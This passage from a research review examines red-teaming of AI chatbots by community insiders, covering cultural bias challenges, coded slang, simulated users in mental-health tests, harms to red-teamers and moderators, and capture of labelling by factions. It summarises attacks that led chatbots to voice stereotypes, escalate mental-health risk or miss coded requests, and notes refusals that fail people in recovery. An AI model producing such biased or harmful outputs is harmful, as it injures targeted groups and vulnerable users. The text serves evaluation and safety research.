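The judges may also have affected it. In the in-person challenge, staff connected with IMDA scored the English responses, while each country had its own annotator for the regional language. The English exchanges also concerned Korean, Indian or Thai culture, so the English scorers may have missed references that a local annotator would have caught. Both percentages are shares of responses that participants had already flagged, so they measure how often the annotators agreed with the participants, not how often the models failed.

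Another 308 people took part online in December 2024. Annotators accepted 1,887 of the 3,104 responses they flagged, or 61 per cent, almost the same share as in person. The in-person experts averaged about 25 accepted failures each in a half-day session, compared with about six per online participant over 12 days. The setting may explain this gap more than expertise does, because people in a room with a deadline have more reason to keep going. Neither group was a sample of outsiders, so the exercise cannot show how many of the failures someone unfamiliar with the culture would have found.

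IMDA found annotation the hardest part of the project. When a man from the Indian state of Bihar asked for help finding a partner, a model suggested cities in Bihar. One participant flagged this as a lack of regional inclusivity, but IMDA notes that people in India commonly look for a partner from their own region. Other requests forced a model to say which of two groups was more likely to commit crimes. The models may have been choosing whichever group was named first. An evaluator could test this without any cultural knowledge by reversing the order.

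Later exercises have been no better suited to measuring what insiders add. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) brought together more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, but it tested whether AI applications leak data. Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026), an online competition, drew 42,329 attacks from 320 participants, or about 132 each. These attacks could be valuable for testing models, but one cannot tell from their number whether local knowledge made them succeed.

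### Exercises on extremism and mental health

Humane Intelligence also ran a competition on extremism with an organisation called Revontulet. The competition, *Bias Bounty 2* (2024), asked contestants to build a program that sorts images into hateful and not hateful, rather than to test a chatbot. The images concerned far-right groups in the Nordic region and the rest of Europe. The competition was about disguised propaganda, so it dealt directly with coded harmful material. But adults could enter without any experience of extremism, and they contributed technical skill. Any insider knowledge would have had to come from the people who chose and labelled the images.

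Other events have brought together professionals. The Integrity Institute's *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (2025) describes a workshop where content-safety staff, campaigners, academics and regulators tested chatbots. Some participants may have been proxy experts on particular harms.

Tests on extremism have usually checked whether a chatbot will produce extremist material on request. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* points out that few studies examine long conversations in which someone is gradually becoming radicalised. Former extremists could be especially useful for testing these conversations because they know what they said before they were openly committed to violence, when a chatbot might have mistaken their remarks for ordinary grievances.

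In mental health, researchers have started to replace human attackers with simulated ones. In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play 30 kinds of user, each combining one of five psychiatric vulnerabilities, such as depression, with one of six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky action. Each kind of user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, producing 810 conversations. Three psychiatrists chose 13 measures of mental-health risk, and another AI model scored every turn on them.

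The chatbots' behaviour tended to become more worrying as conversations went on, which a study of single questions would have missed. Newer chatbots were generally safer than older ones, except for the Grok models. Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that human red-teamers cover too few situations and may rely on stereotyped tactics that trigger failures quickly but do not resemble real conversations.

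Simulation can cover more ground, since few projects could pay people to hold hundreds of long conversations for every new model. But a simulated user can only use language that its underlying AI model has learned. If teenagers adopt a new word for self-harm, the simulated teenager will not use it, and the chatbot will appear safer than it is. The AI judge could miss the same word, even though its scores correlated closely (0.9) with those of a second AI judge. It would make sense for people with lived experience to supply the language and typical situations, and for the simulation to repeat them across many chatbots.

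### Whose harms go untested?

Developers and academics who cannot organise a red-team often use a public dataset of attacks written by others. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who had created or reused such datasets. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. Some had collaborated with biologists or cognitive scientists on other projects, but none reported working with anyone outside computer science on red-teaming.

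The ten people who reused existing datasets usually adopted those datasets' definitions of harm too. Others chose harms according to their own priorities. One focused on illegal activity because it seemed the most important and straightforward category. A team studying stigma kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. Another interviewee was unsure whether requests about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from that where he worked.

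Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that their interviewees often did not address who might be harmed. They tended to imagine a general user, without considering teenagers or older people separately. Nineteen of the 22 tested only single exchanges, so their datasets would miss harm that develops over a conversation. Eight had people check at least some of the results, but most had no particular criteria for choosing these people. One described his evaluators as well educated and good at English, which does not qualify them to recognise drug slang.

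The software researchers use to build these datasets creates another problem for coded language. One interviewee searched real conversations for attacks with OpenAI's moderation tool, then kept only those whose answers a second safety program classed as harmful. If neither program recognised a code, a request that used it would never enter the dataset. Models tested on that dataset would appear to have no trouble with coded requests. Another interviewee used three automatic evaluators, one of which only searched for harmful words. He knew this method made many mistakes, and it is especially unsuitable for coded language.

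These datasets also give credit only for harmful answers. Many interviewees measured success by the share of attacks that worked, and the STAR and Singapore attackers tried to make a model break a rule or show bias. None of these approaches counts a refusal as a failure, but a refusal may be the worst outcome for someone in recovery who asks for help in their community's slang. Red-teamers with lived experience could look for such refusals, but only if the organisers make this part of the task.

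The interviews are not representative of all red-teaming, because Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recruited people through public datasets and papers, and only three of the 22 worked in industry. Companies such as OpenAI do consult outside experts, as Ahmad and colleagues describe. The findings matter most for academic work and for anyone who relies on public test sets. Researchers outside these companies may also struggle to do better, since one interviewee's lab lost access to OpenAI's models after its safety tests broke the company's terms of use.

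### How much of this evidence concerns coded slang?

Very little of the red-teaming evidence concerns coded language. STAR comes closest with its finding that in-group judges objected to indirect references more often than other judges did. Its participants were members of targeted groups, chosen by race and gender, and had no special reason to know the vocabulary of the people who attack them. They also worked only in English in the United States. Singapore's experts found meanings hidden in names and idioms, but these are part of a country's general culture, and millions of people understand them. No published exercise appears to have asked former extremists, people who use drugs or people with experience of self-harm to test a chatbot in their own slang, and then compared their results with those of outsiders.

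Insiders may have a larger advantage in such a test than STAR found. Most adults in the United States know the common stereotypes about race and gender well enough to write a plausible attack, but outsiders can't use a code they have never seen. On the other hand, current models may already interpret much of the slang correctly, so putting a request into code would not disguise it. Insiders might then find few failures, which would be reassuring.

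Researchers could find out by giving insiders and outsiders the same model and the same amount of time, and letting both choose what to try. Insiders and outsiders would then judge every conversation without knowing who had conducted it. Researchers could separate skill at attacking from differences in judging by comparing attackers scored by the same judges, and judges scoring the same conversations.

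Researchers should count distinct weaknesses as well as successful attempts. Suppose insiders and outsiders each succeed in 30 of 100 attempts. If both groups exploit the same ten weaknesses, the developer learns nothing extra from the insiders, but if each group exploits ten that the other missed, adding insiders doubles the number of problems the developer can fix.

A third group of attackers, outsiders with a glossary written by insiders, would help a developer decide whom to hire. If this group found nearly as many weaknesses as the insiders, the developer could pay insiders to write and update the glossary and leave the attacks to its usual testers. If it found far fewer, the insiders' advantage would probably come from knowledge a glossary leaves out, such as how community members start a conversation and what they don't say.

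## What does the work do to insiders?

Target insiders who red-team a chatbot may spend hours persuading it to insult people like them. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured how 45 minutes of this work affected 20 people in South Korea. All had attended universities outside Seoul, and many South Koreans assume such people are less able than graduates of the capital's prestigious universities. The stereotype can count against them in job applications, dating and marriage.

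### Attacking a stereotype about oneself

The researchers warned applicants about offensive content and gave them a questionnaire on trauma symptoms. They turned away seven who reported signs of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or being constantly on guard. The 20 participants had a short lesson on AI bias and red-teaming, then tried to make a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT, express the stereotype. The participants judged the answers themselves, counting 52 of their 82 attempts as successful, 14 as ambiguous and 16 as failures.

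Participants answered the same questions about their feelings immediately before and after the task.

| | What it measures | Change | Effect size (d) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Distress at that moment, from 0 to 100 | Rose | 1.08 | under 0.001 |
| Negative affect | Unpleasant emotions | Rose | 1.00 | under 0.001 |
| Stigma consciousness | Expecting others to judge them by their university | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
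| Collective self-esteem | How they value their group and think others value it | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Individual self-esteem | How they value themselves | Not significant | 0.27 | 0.241 |
| Positive affect | Pleasant emotions | Not significant | 0.08 | 0.708 |

The effect size is Cohen's d, which for before-and-after scores is:

d = average change / standard deviation of the changes

The last two values in the table are calculated from the published test statistics. If the changes follow a bell curve, a d of 1.08 means that about 86 per cent of people became more distressed. It does not measure how much their distress rose, because a small, consistent rise can produce the same d as a large, uneven one.

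The rise in distress is convincing even with 20 people, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for d runs from about 0.5 to 1.6. The fall in collective self-esteem is less certain, because its p-value is barely under 0.05 and a standard correction for testing six outcomes would require one below about 0.008.

Individual self-esteem scores fell slightly, and the confidence interval for d runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, so individual self-esteem could have fallen as much as collective self-esteem did. Kim and colleagues instead suggest that it did not change because participants protected themselves psychologically, for instance by treating their pain as a contribution to others.

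Five participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and accepted the chatbot's insults instead of contesting them. Others felt ashamed, drained or pessimistic about their future. Another participant explained why a chatbot's prejudice was hard to dismiss: "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Participants knew that chatbots learn from huge amounts of text, and some took the answers to reflect what most people secretly think.

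Writing the attacks could also hurt. One man felt ashamed even though all his attempts failed, because he had drawn on his own experiences to try to get the chatbot to call him inferior. Hiding or softening the chatbot's answers would not have prevented his shame.

Yet 14 of the 20 said the session was too short. Many took pride in successful attacks, felt they were protecting others like them, and wanted to take part again. This is good evidence that they valued the work, but not that it was safe, because they had volunteered despite a warning and gave these opinions to the team running the study.

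### What caused the distress, and did it last?

The study had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the distress came from being the target of the stereotype. Outsiders might also have found it unpleasant to extract insults from a chatbot. Some of the change may reflect a hard and unfamiliar task. Participants rated their effort at 8.4 out of 10, and those who found the task more frustrating tended to have a larger rise in negative affect (correlation of 0.54).

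Participants completed the second set of questionnaires straight after the task, before a meditation break and a debriefing. The scores may therefore reflect how they felt at their worst moment, and they don't measure whether the break or debriefing helped. No participant reported lasting distress to the researchers, but nobody measured it weeks later.

Screening could bias the result in the other direction, because the seven excluded applicants might have suffered more than the people who took part. A project that recruits without screening should not assume its red-teamers will react as mildly.

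### Evidence from content moderators

Most of what researchers know about longer exposure comes from content moderators, who review disturbing material for a living. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient who developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from the job. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) reports on a lawsuit in Kenya, and the dispute continues, according to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026). These cases suggest that the harm can be serious, but they don't show how common it is.

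*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. It also compared 19 moderators in the United States with 26 data labellers and technical support workers who did not expect to see distressing content. The table shows the percentage of each group whose questionnaire scores suggested a clinical problem.

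| | International moderators | US moderators | US comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 166 | 19 | 26 |
| PTSD (%) | 25.9 | 26.3 | 15.4 |
| Depression (%) | 48.5 | 42.1 | 30.8 |
| Physical symptoms, such as headaches (%) | 68.7 | 89.5 | 50.0 |
| Harmful drinking (%) | 18.3 | 10.5 | 38.5 |

Nearly a third of the comparison group also scored above the threshold for depression, so the moderators' figures alone could lead readers to overestimate how much of the moderators' depression the job caused.

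Trained interviewers then assessed the American workers. They rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe than the comparison group's (d = 1.50 between groups), but diagnosed PTSD in only one of the 19 moderators. The moderators' average was about 5 on a scale that runs to 80. The gap is partly due to the method, because interviewers rated symptoms only for people with a qualifying traumatic exposure, which could include disturbing content seen at work. All 19 moderators qualified, but the published averages imply that nearly everyone in the comparison group received a zero.

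The results for mood are more worrying. Moderators were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, probably six of the 19 compared with one of the 26. They were also about twice as likely to have ever had major depression. Some may have had it before taking the job, so moderation may not have caused the whole difference.

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company and found moderate to severe distress in 24.4 per cent. An earlier anonymous online survey, open to anyone, found it in 34.6 per cent. The newer figure is less likely to be inflated by distressed people choosing to respond, because most of the company's moderators took part. However, it describes only one employer.

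### Is playing the attacker worse than looking?

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that actively helping to produce harmful material can hurt red-teamers more than exposure alone. They cite research on American veterans in which those who had killed had more PTSD symptoms, even after researchers controlled for exposure to violence. They also cite a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a computer character they knew was not real. The stress was weaker, but still present, when they communicated with the character only by text.

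The argument is plausible, but its comparisons are loose. Killing a person is very different from coaxing a sentence out of a chatbot, and stress during an experiment may pass quickly. Pendse and colleagues present no new data on red-teamers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that there was little empirical research on red-teamers' mental health at the time.

The most direct evidence comes from *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI, and interviewed 22. One interviewee read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there used language, then shared this with the team. The researchers found that the better people were at red-teaming, the worse they could feel about themselves. They describe this as moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own values.

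Only nine of the survey respondents did any red-teaming, however. When the researchers presented their findings to 14 workers in later workshops, moral injury was among the problems participants were least inclined to recognise. Some red-teamers clearly suffer from it, but the study cannot show what proportion of them do.

### Does a shared identity add to the harm?

There are good reasons to expect the work to harm insiders. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which hate speech harmed readers who shared the targeted identity, even when it was not aimed at them personally. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees wanted diverse red teams but warned that repeatedly seeing offensive material about oneself could have long-term effects. The Korean participants also came to believe that others saw their group more negatively, a harm that an outsider could not experience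 in the same way.

None of this measures the extra harm. To do so, researchers could have insiders and outsiders attack a model with stereotypes about the insiders' group and, in another session, about a group to which neither belongs. The extra harm would be:

(insiders' distress about own group − insiders' distress about other group) − (outsiders' distress about insiders' group − outsiders' distress about other group)

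Suppose insiders' distress rises by 25 points when the stereotypes concern their own group and by 15 when they concern the other group, while outsiders' distress rises by 14 and 12 for the same stereotypes. The extra harm to insiders is (25 − 15) − (14 − 12), or 8 points. This calculation removes the strain of red-teaming itself and adjusts for one stereotype being nastier than the other.

Speaker insiders may be harmed in different ways. A former extremist could feel guilty when reading slogans they once posted. The Chicago experts recognised dead local rappers in the pictures they labelled, and someone with their background might come across a picture of a dead friend. These harms depend more on a person's history than on group membership, so matching people by race or gender would not reveal them.

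### Relapse and re-traumatisation

The work could also revive old behaviour in people with a history of self-harm, drug use or extremism. The studies described above cannot show how often this happens, because they did not compare people with and without such a history.

The closest evidence concerns re-traumatisation. Spence and DeMarco cite a systematic review of legal professionals whose clients had experienced trauma. Professionals with a personal history of trauma were more likely to have secondary trauma, meaning symptoms caused by exposure to other people's suffering. This is a reason for caution with insiders who have been abused or seen violence. But the review found an association in a different profession, and a history of addiction or extremism is not the same as a history of trauma.

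The danger probably varies with the material. Descriptions of self-harm or drug use could trigger an urge to relapse, while former extremists may be more at risk from the ideas and from renewed contact with old friends. Pendse and colleagues cite reports of moderators adopting fringe views after repeated exposure, though those moderators had not been recruited for an extremist past. Relapse among former extremists appears to be uncommon, but that finding may not hold for people who read propaganda every day as part of their job.

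One precaution is to agree on warning signs in advance. Pendse and colleagues describe how journalists can write down the ways stress usually affects their behaviour, emotions, sense of purpose and body. An annotator in recovery could make a similar list with someone they trust and decide which signs mean they should stop. Support also needs to last long enough. Participants in the Korean study could ask for free counselling for a week afterwards, which may be too short if problems emerge slowly.

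### Limits on exposure

*NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024), a survey of research on replying to hate speech, considers it enough to explain the purpose of the work, label for no more than three hours a day, take regular breaks and hold meetings where problems can come up. But the international moderators in Gauthier and colleagues' study also spent an average of three hours a day on distressing content, and nearly half of them had scores suggesting depression. Although they probably saw worse material than most text annotators do, their results give little reason to regard three hours as safe.

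Hours may not be the right thing to limit. In the same sample, moderators who spent more hours a day on distressing content did not have significantly worse PTSD or depression symptoms. General stress and avoidant coping, such as denial or drinking, were better predictors, and a poor workplace culture was associated with more depression. Spence and DeMarco, however, found that moderators who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The weekly or monthly group scored about the same as people who saw it less often.

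These results may be compatible. Most of Gauthier and colleagues' moderators probably saw distressing content every working day, so the study could not compare daily exposure with occasional exposure. If daily exposure is what matters, insiders might benefit more from whole days away from the material than from slightly shorter shifts. Distress could also be a cause rather than a result, since people who are already distressed may find more content upsetting. A project could test whether the schedule affects distress by randomly assigning annotators to different schedules with the same total hours.

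### Breaks and softened text

The evidence on breaks is mixed. Park and colleagues describe one study in which pleasant videos during breaks improved the mood of people labelling footage of car accidents, and another in which cute or relaxing pictures did not help people moderating sexist, racist and threatening text. Insiders who label coded language mostly read text, so the second study is closer to their work.

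Park and colleagues built a system that hides the group under attack and replaces offensive expressions with milder ones. They tested it with 80 people, who each moderated 100 Korean comments. One group of 20 saw the original text, and three other groups of 20 saw versions with the target hidden, the insults softened, or both, with a button to reveal the original. People who used the system rated the comments as less hateful, and those interviewed said it protected them. But users' mood and fatigue were no better than those of the group that saw the original text.

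Comparing groups of 20 would reliably detect only a large benefit, so a smaller one remains possible. Most participants had never worked as moderators, and the session lasted about an hour. The system did not make their decisions less accurate, but it could do so with coded language, where the exact word or the target's identity may be the only clue and softening the content could remove it.

Red-teamers can also use prompts that someone else has written. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees liked working from a prepared list because they did not feel responsible for inventing the prompts. Insiders might feel similar relief if they supplied a glossary and outsiders wrote the attacks from it. This would have spared the Korean participants from turning their own humiliations into prompts, though they believed those experiences made their attacks better.

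### Debriefing, training and counselling

Actors debrief to separate themselves from a role, and Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers do the same. Red-teamers could discuss how an attack felt as well as whether it worked, and use a separate computer profile when playing a malicious user. These ideas are sensible and take little effort, but they come from other professions, and Pendse and colleagues did not test them on red-teamers.

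Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs for about a year. TaskUs screened applicants and gave moderators paid time for resilience training sessions. The moderators' secondary traumatic stress did not rise significantly, but their burnout and resilience worsened slightly.

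The researchers all worked for TaskUs and had no control group, which makes this result less reassuring. Only 131 moderators remained in the data at the last measurement. The published averages imply that those 131 started with a stress score of 20.2, compared with about 21.8 for the 180 who dropped out of the data. The people most at risk may therefore have been the most likely to be missing from the final results.

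Counselling is hard to evaluate because people in distress have more reason to seek it. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who used wellbeing services had less secondary trauma than those who didn't, but the two groups did not differ significantly in general distress. About 61 per cent of participants said the service made them feel valued or heard, and 40 per cent thought it had improved their mental health. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were more distressed. Speaker insiders may have more to worry about, since an honest conversation with a counsellor could touch on crimes or drug use. A counsellor independent of the employer would be easier to trust.

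All nine red-teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey had access to professional support, but only five used it. One interviewee said that wellbeing sessions were not for vendors, meaning people employed through an outside company. Projects often hire insiders on short contracts, so they should check that these workers are eligible for support.

### Pay and the right to stop

Kim and colleagues promised participants full pay even if they stopped early, which removed an obvious pressure to continue. Only one person stopped, ten minutes before the end, so at least four of the five who had worrying reactions continued for the full 45 minutes. People may keep working out of a sense of mission even when their pay doesn't depend on it. Someone therefore needs to watch for distress and be willing to end a session, as the Korean team was.

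Paying for each successful attack would undermine participants' right to stop and reward them for pushing themselves towards the most painful material. An hourly rate avoids this. The Korean participants received $38 for two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour. *Directed Social Regard* (2026) paid four temporary workers $15 an hour to label potentially toxic text for about 20 hours a week. The sociologists who labelled extremist slang earned $37 an hour. The jobs and places differ, but a project that pays insiders less than scholars should have a better reason than the insiders' lack of a degree.

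Well-paid workers can still be distressed. Signs of depression were common among both the American and international moderators in Gauthier and colleagues' study, although more than half of the Americans earned at least $90,000 a year and most of the international moderators earned $30,000 or less. Pay matters more for whether someone can afford to leave. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers, describes low wages, unpaid training and a lack of mental health protections. A worker who faces all of these has little freedom to turn down a distressing task.

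### Screening out the people who know most

The Korean study recruited people hurt by the stereotype, then excluded those with signs of trauma. Both decisions were reasonable, but they conflict, because the worst experiences of discrimination, addiction or violence may give someone knowledge that others lack and also cause the symptoms that disqualify them.

Screening is also imprecise. A quarter of the people who passed the Korean questionnaire still had worrying reactions, and nobody knows how the seven excluded applicants would have coped. Suppose a task would seriously distress 20 of 100 applicants. A test that identifies 15 of them and wrongly flags a quarter of the other 80 would exclude 35 people, 20 of whom would have been fine. If a project needs someone who knows a particular group's code, those 20 could include the only suitable person.

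Asking about personal history has drawbacks too, including the legal risks of recording drug use or crime. For *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, researchers told annotators that they might see misogyny, transphobia and references to gender-based violence, but did not require them to disclose whether they had experienced such harm. This respects privacy and lets people judge for themselves what they can handle, though some will misjudge it. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees had expected the work to be "a really easy job" and found that it was not.

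A project could reduce the conflict by screening people for particular tasks instead of for the whole project. An independent clinician could discuss the work with each applicant and tell the project only which tasks are suitable, without sharing the applicant's history. Someone who should not spend an afternoon attacking a chatbot might still be able to explain a few unfamiliar terms.

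## Can a faction or a sponsor capture the labels?

A faction or sponsor captures the labels or tests when it controls them and uses that control to serve its own interest. One faction may speak for a divided community, or insiders may protect coded language by mislabelling it or by telling its users what moderators know. A company may consult insiders to look responsible and then ignore them. Police may use insiders' labels against the insiders' own community. Documented cases from annotation projects are scarce, so most of the evidence comes from content moderation, crowd rating and Wikipedia.

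### One faction speaks for everyone

*What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* (Iyer, 2025) describes research on posts about the 2020–22 war in northern Ethiopia. The researchers interviewed 15 former moderators who worked for a large platform through an outsourcing company. The company settled disagreements by majority vote, and the larger ethnic or gender group consistently won, whether or not it was right. If most of the moderators come from one side of a conflict and honestly see it that side's way, that side will win most votes without conspiring.

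The researchers also had seven journalists, campaigners and former moderators label posts about the war and then discuss their disagreements. The labels they reached by discussion differed from the majority vote in 51 per cent of cases. These labels were not necessarily more accurate, since one persuasive person sometimes won over the rest.

Recruitment can favour a faction before anyone votes. In Chicago, one violence prevention organisation chose both community experts. The annotators of reclaimed slurs came from networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers. A partner organisation can vouch for people and save months of searching, but its contacts determine which part of the community the project hears from. Suppose a community is evenly divided over whether an expression is abusive, but 80 per cent of the partner's contacts think it is. If the project picks five contacts at random,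 there is a 94 per cent chance that most of them will call the expression abusive. The project would then report that the community considers it abusive, even though the community is evenly divided and everyone answered honestly.

Croatian Wikipedia is an extreme example of what a faction can do once it controls the rules. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes how a small group of administrators ran it from at least 2011 to 2020 and introduced far-right bias. For several years, its article on Jasenovac, a Second World War concentration and extermination camp, called it a "collection and labor camp". One interviewee recalled that an administrator had cited a policy against hate speech to block an editor who pointed out the bias. According to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*,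 an administrator also used sockpuppets, fake accounts run by one person, to manipulate discussions and elections.

Serbian Wikipedia is roughly as old and faced similar threats, but largely escaped capture. Kharazian and colleagues attribute this partly to its early openness to newcomers and its formal rules, including a procedure for removing administrators. Voters in its administrator elections needed recent edits and an account that had been active for at least three months, which made sockpuppets less useful. Wikipedia editors write articles instead of labelling posts, so this is only an analogy. But a labelling project would have similar weaknesses if its first few recruits chose all the others and nobody could remove them.

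### Shielding a code

Published cases of annotators deliberately mislabelling a code to protect it, or warning the people who use it, are hard to find. Such cases may be rare, or they may go unnoticed because a lie about an obscure word looks like an honest mistake.

The nearest documented case involves threats against moderators in Kenya. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2024), they said in court papers that an Ethiopian rebel group, the Oromo Liberation Army, had told them to stop removing its posts. One message listed a moderator's name and address and those of his colleagues. The moderators said that when they reported the threats, their employer, the contractor Sama, first accused them of making the threats up, though it later sent one of them to a safehouse. A group that wants to protect its posts may find it easier to threaten insiders than strangers, because it may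 know the insiders' families.

### How many colluders does it take?

A leak takes only one person, but changing a label usually takes several, because projects combine people's votes. Suppose a project draws five voters at random from a large pool. A share p of the pool colludes and votes together, while everyone else votes correctly. The colluders win if they fill at least three of the five places:

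chance that colluders win = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The terms are the probabilities of drawing exactly three, four and five colluders. If a fifth of the pool colludes, these probabilities are 0.0512, 0.0064 and 0.0003, so the colluders win about 6 per cent of votes. If the faction doubles to two fifths of the pool, it wins about 32 per cent, more than five times as many.

Honest voters will probably miss some coded language, so the last column of the table shows the results if each one independently misses the code a fifth of the time.

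| Colluders in the pool (%) | Wrong results if honest voters are always right (%) | Wrong results if honest voters miss the code a fifth of the time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 13.8 |
| 20 | 5.8 | 25.1 |
| 30 | 16.3 | 38.9 |
| 40 | 31.7 | 53.7 |

Small pools are easier to capture because a few friends can make up a large share of them. A faction needs 400 people to reach two fifths of a pool of 1,000, but only eight in a pool of 20. Those eight would win about 30 per cent of votes. Gebrekidan (2024), who used to moderate Facebook posts for Sama, reports in *Content moderation* that the company had about 20 moderators for one African language and ran four shifts. If the 20 were evenly spread, each shift would have five, and three friends on the same shift could win every vote held within it.

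Some rating systems are easier to capture than a majority vote. On the social network X, users write "Community Notes" that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. A note appears only if its estimated helpfulness is high enough, so colluding raters can block it without winning a majority. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's algorithm on simulated ratings by 10,750 raters. When about 20 per cent of the raters colluded against notes with a particular slant, none of the helpful notes with that slant appeared, while other notes were unaffected. In the most vulnerable conditions, when honest raters were also biased, about 5 per cent could suppress nine in ten of the targeted notes. These percentages depend on the simulation's assumptions and may not apply to a labelling project.

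### Why agreement scores miss a unanimous faction

The Community Notes algorithm tries to remove unreliable raters by checking how often their ratings match its final decisions. Truong and colleagues simulated raters who marked down every helpful note. The filter stopped catching them once they made up about 12 per cent of the pool, because by then their ratings had changed the decisions used to check them.

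Agreement scores have a similar weakness, since annotators who collude on a lie can agree as closely as those who make the same mistake. Suppose 100 posts include 30 that are openly harmful and five that use a code a faction wants to hide. Two members of the faction flag the 30 and leave the five unflagged, so they agree on every post and Krippendorff's alpha is 1. If an honest insider who flags all 35 replaces one of them, alpha falls to 0.89. A project that took agreement as a sign of quality would prefer the two colluders. With more annotators, a rule that dropped whoever disagreed most could remove the only honest one. The project therefore needs evidence from outside the group to detect a shared lie.

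### Consulted but ignored

Meta's Trusted Partner programme gives selected organisations a direct channel for reporting harmful posts. According to Internews' *Safety at Stake* (2023), Meta never responded to some of these reports. One partner said a reply could take five months and wished it had never joined. Internews had been a partner since at least 2018, so it knew the programme well but also had an interest in changing it.

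Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* gives a more favourable account. Meta escalated over 40 reported items for further policy review in the second quarter of 2022 and over 600 in the same quarter of 2024. The increase suggests that Meta took more of the reports seriously, but these figures do not measure how often reports led to a policy change or how long partners waited.

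The Kenyan court papers also allege that Meta ignored experts it had hired to tackle hate speech in Ethiopia. One of them, who supervised dozens of moderators, said she had to keep reviewing hateful posts that Meta's rules did not let her team remove. In WNYC Studios' *Ethiopian NGOs Say Facebook Ignored Warnings About Hate Speech*, the reporter Tekendra Parmar says Facebook cited such experts to show the press that it took the problem seriously, but often ignored their advice internally.

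A company may have good reasons to reject an expert's advice, but it is misleading for the company to then cite the expert's involvement as evidence that its decisions are sound. Publishing how often insiders' advice changed a label or a rule would let others judge how much influence the insiders had.

### Police and insiders' knowledge

Police in the United States already use social media to build cases against alleged gang members. *Stop and Frisk Online* (Patton, Brunton and colleagues, 2017) discusses this practice and the arrest of 103 alleged gang members in Harlem in 2014. *Finding Street Gang Members on Twitter* (2016) tests whether software can identify gang members' profiles, and argues that this could improve surveillance. Insiders' labels would be useful for training such software, though there seems to be no confirmed case of police reusing labels that insiders made for another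 purpose.

The closest case involves labels made by outsiders. The Intercept's *Twitter Surveillance Startup Targets Communities of Color for Police* (2020) cites anonymous sources who said that staff at Dataminr marked tweets as showing a "possible gang member" and sent them to police. The staff had no formal training in identifying gang members and sometimes deferred to former police officers. Dataminr denied that its police product identified signs of violent gang association. It called these staff "Domain Experts", the term Frey and colleagues use for the former gang members in Chicago, so it may be hard to tell from a job title who labelled a post.

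Police can also influence a platform directly by telling it what a code means. *UK drill music* (2022), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, concerns a song by the London rapper Chinx (OS). Drill is a kind of rap that often describes local violence with bravado. To count as a veiled threat under Meta's rules, a post needs both a sign of a threat, such as a reference to past violence, and confirmation from someone with local knowledge. The Metropolitan Police reported the song and then supplied the confirmation. Meta removed 52 posts by hand, and its software removed another 112.

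The Board overturned the decision for lack of evidence of a credible threat. Meta had also misunderstood the lyrics, taking "mash" to mean cannabis when the Board's experts took it to mean a gun. The experts' reading was more violent, but the Board did not think a reference to a shooting five years earlier was enough to show present danger. In the year to May 2022, the force made 992 requests to social media and streaming companies to review or remove content. All of them concerned drill, which is especially popular with young Black people in Britain. The companies removed content in 879 cases.

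### Remedies and their costs

Recruiting through several channels makes it harder for one faction to dominate. A project could recruit through rival community organisations and an open call, then compare the labels from each source. This takes longer and will produce more honest disagreement, and colluders could apply together through the open call. A waiting period like Serbian Wikipedia's would help against fake accounts but would delay urgent work.

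Hidden test items can catch some dishonest annotators. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical project that screens out anyone who does not label several plainly toxic tweets as toxic. To catch someone who lies only about a new code, the project would need a separate group of insiders to supply items containing it. If each item had a 5 per cent chance of containing the code, a test of 20 items would include it at least once about 64 per cent of the time. A single wrong answer could be a mistake, so the project should ask for an explanation before dismissing anyone.

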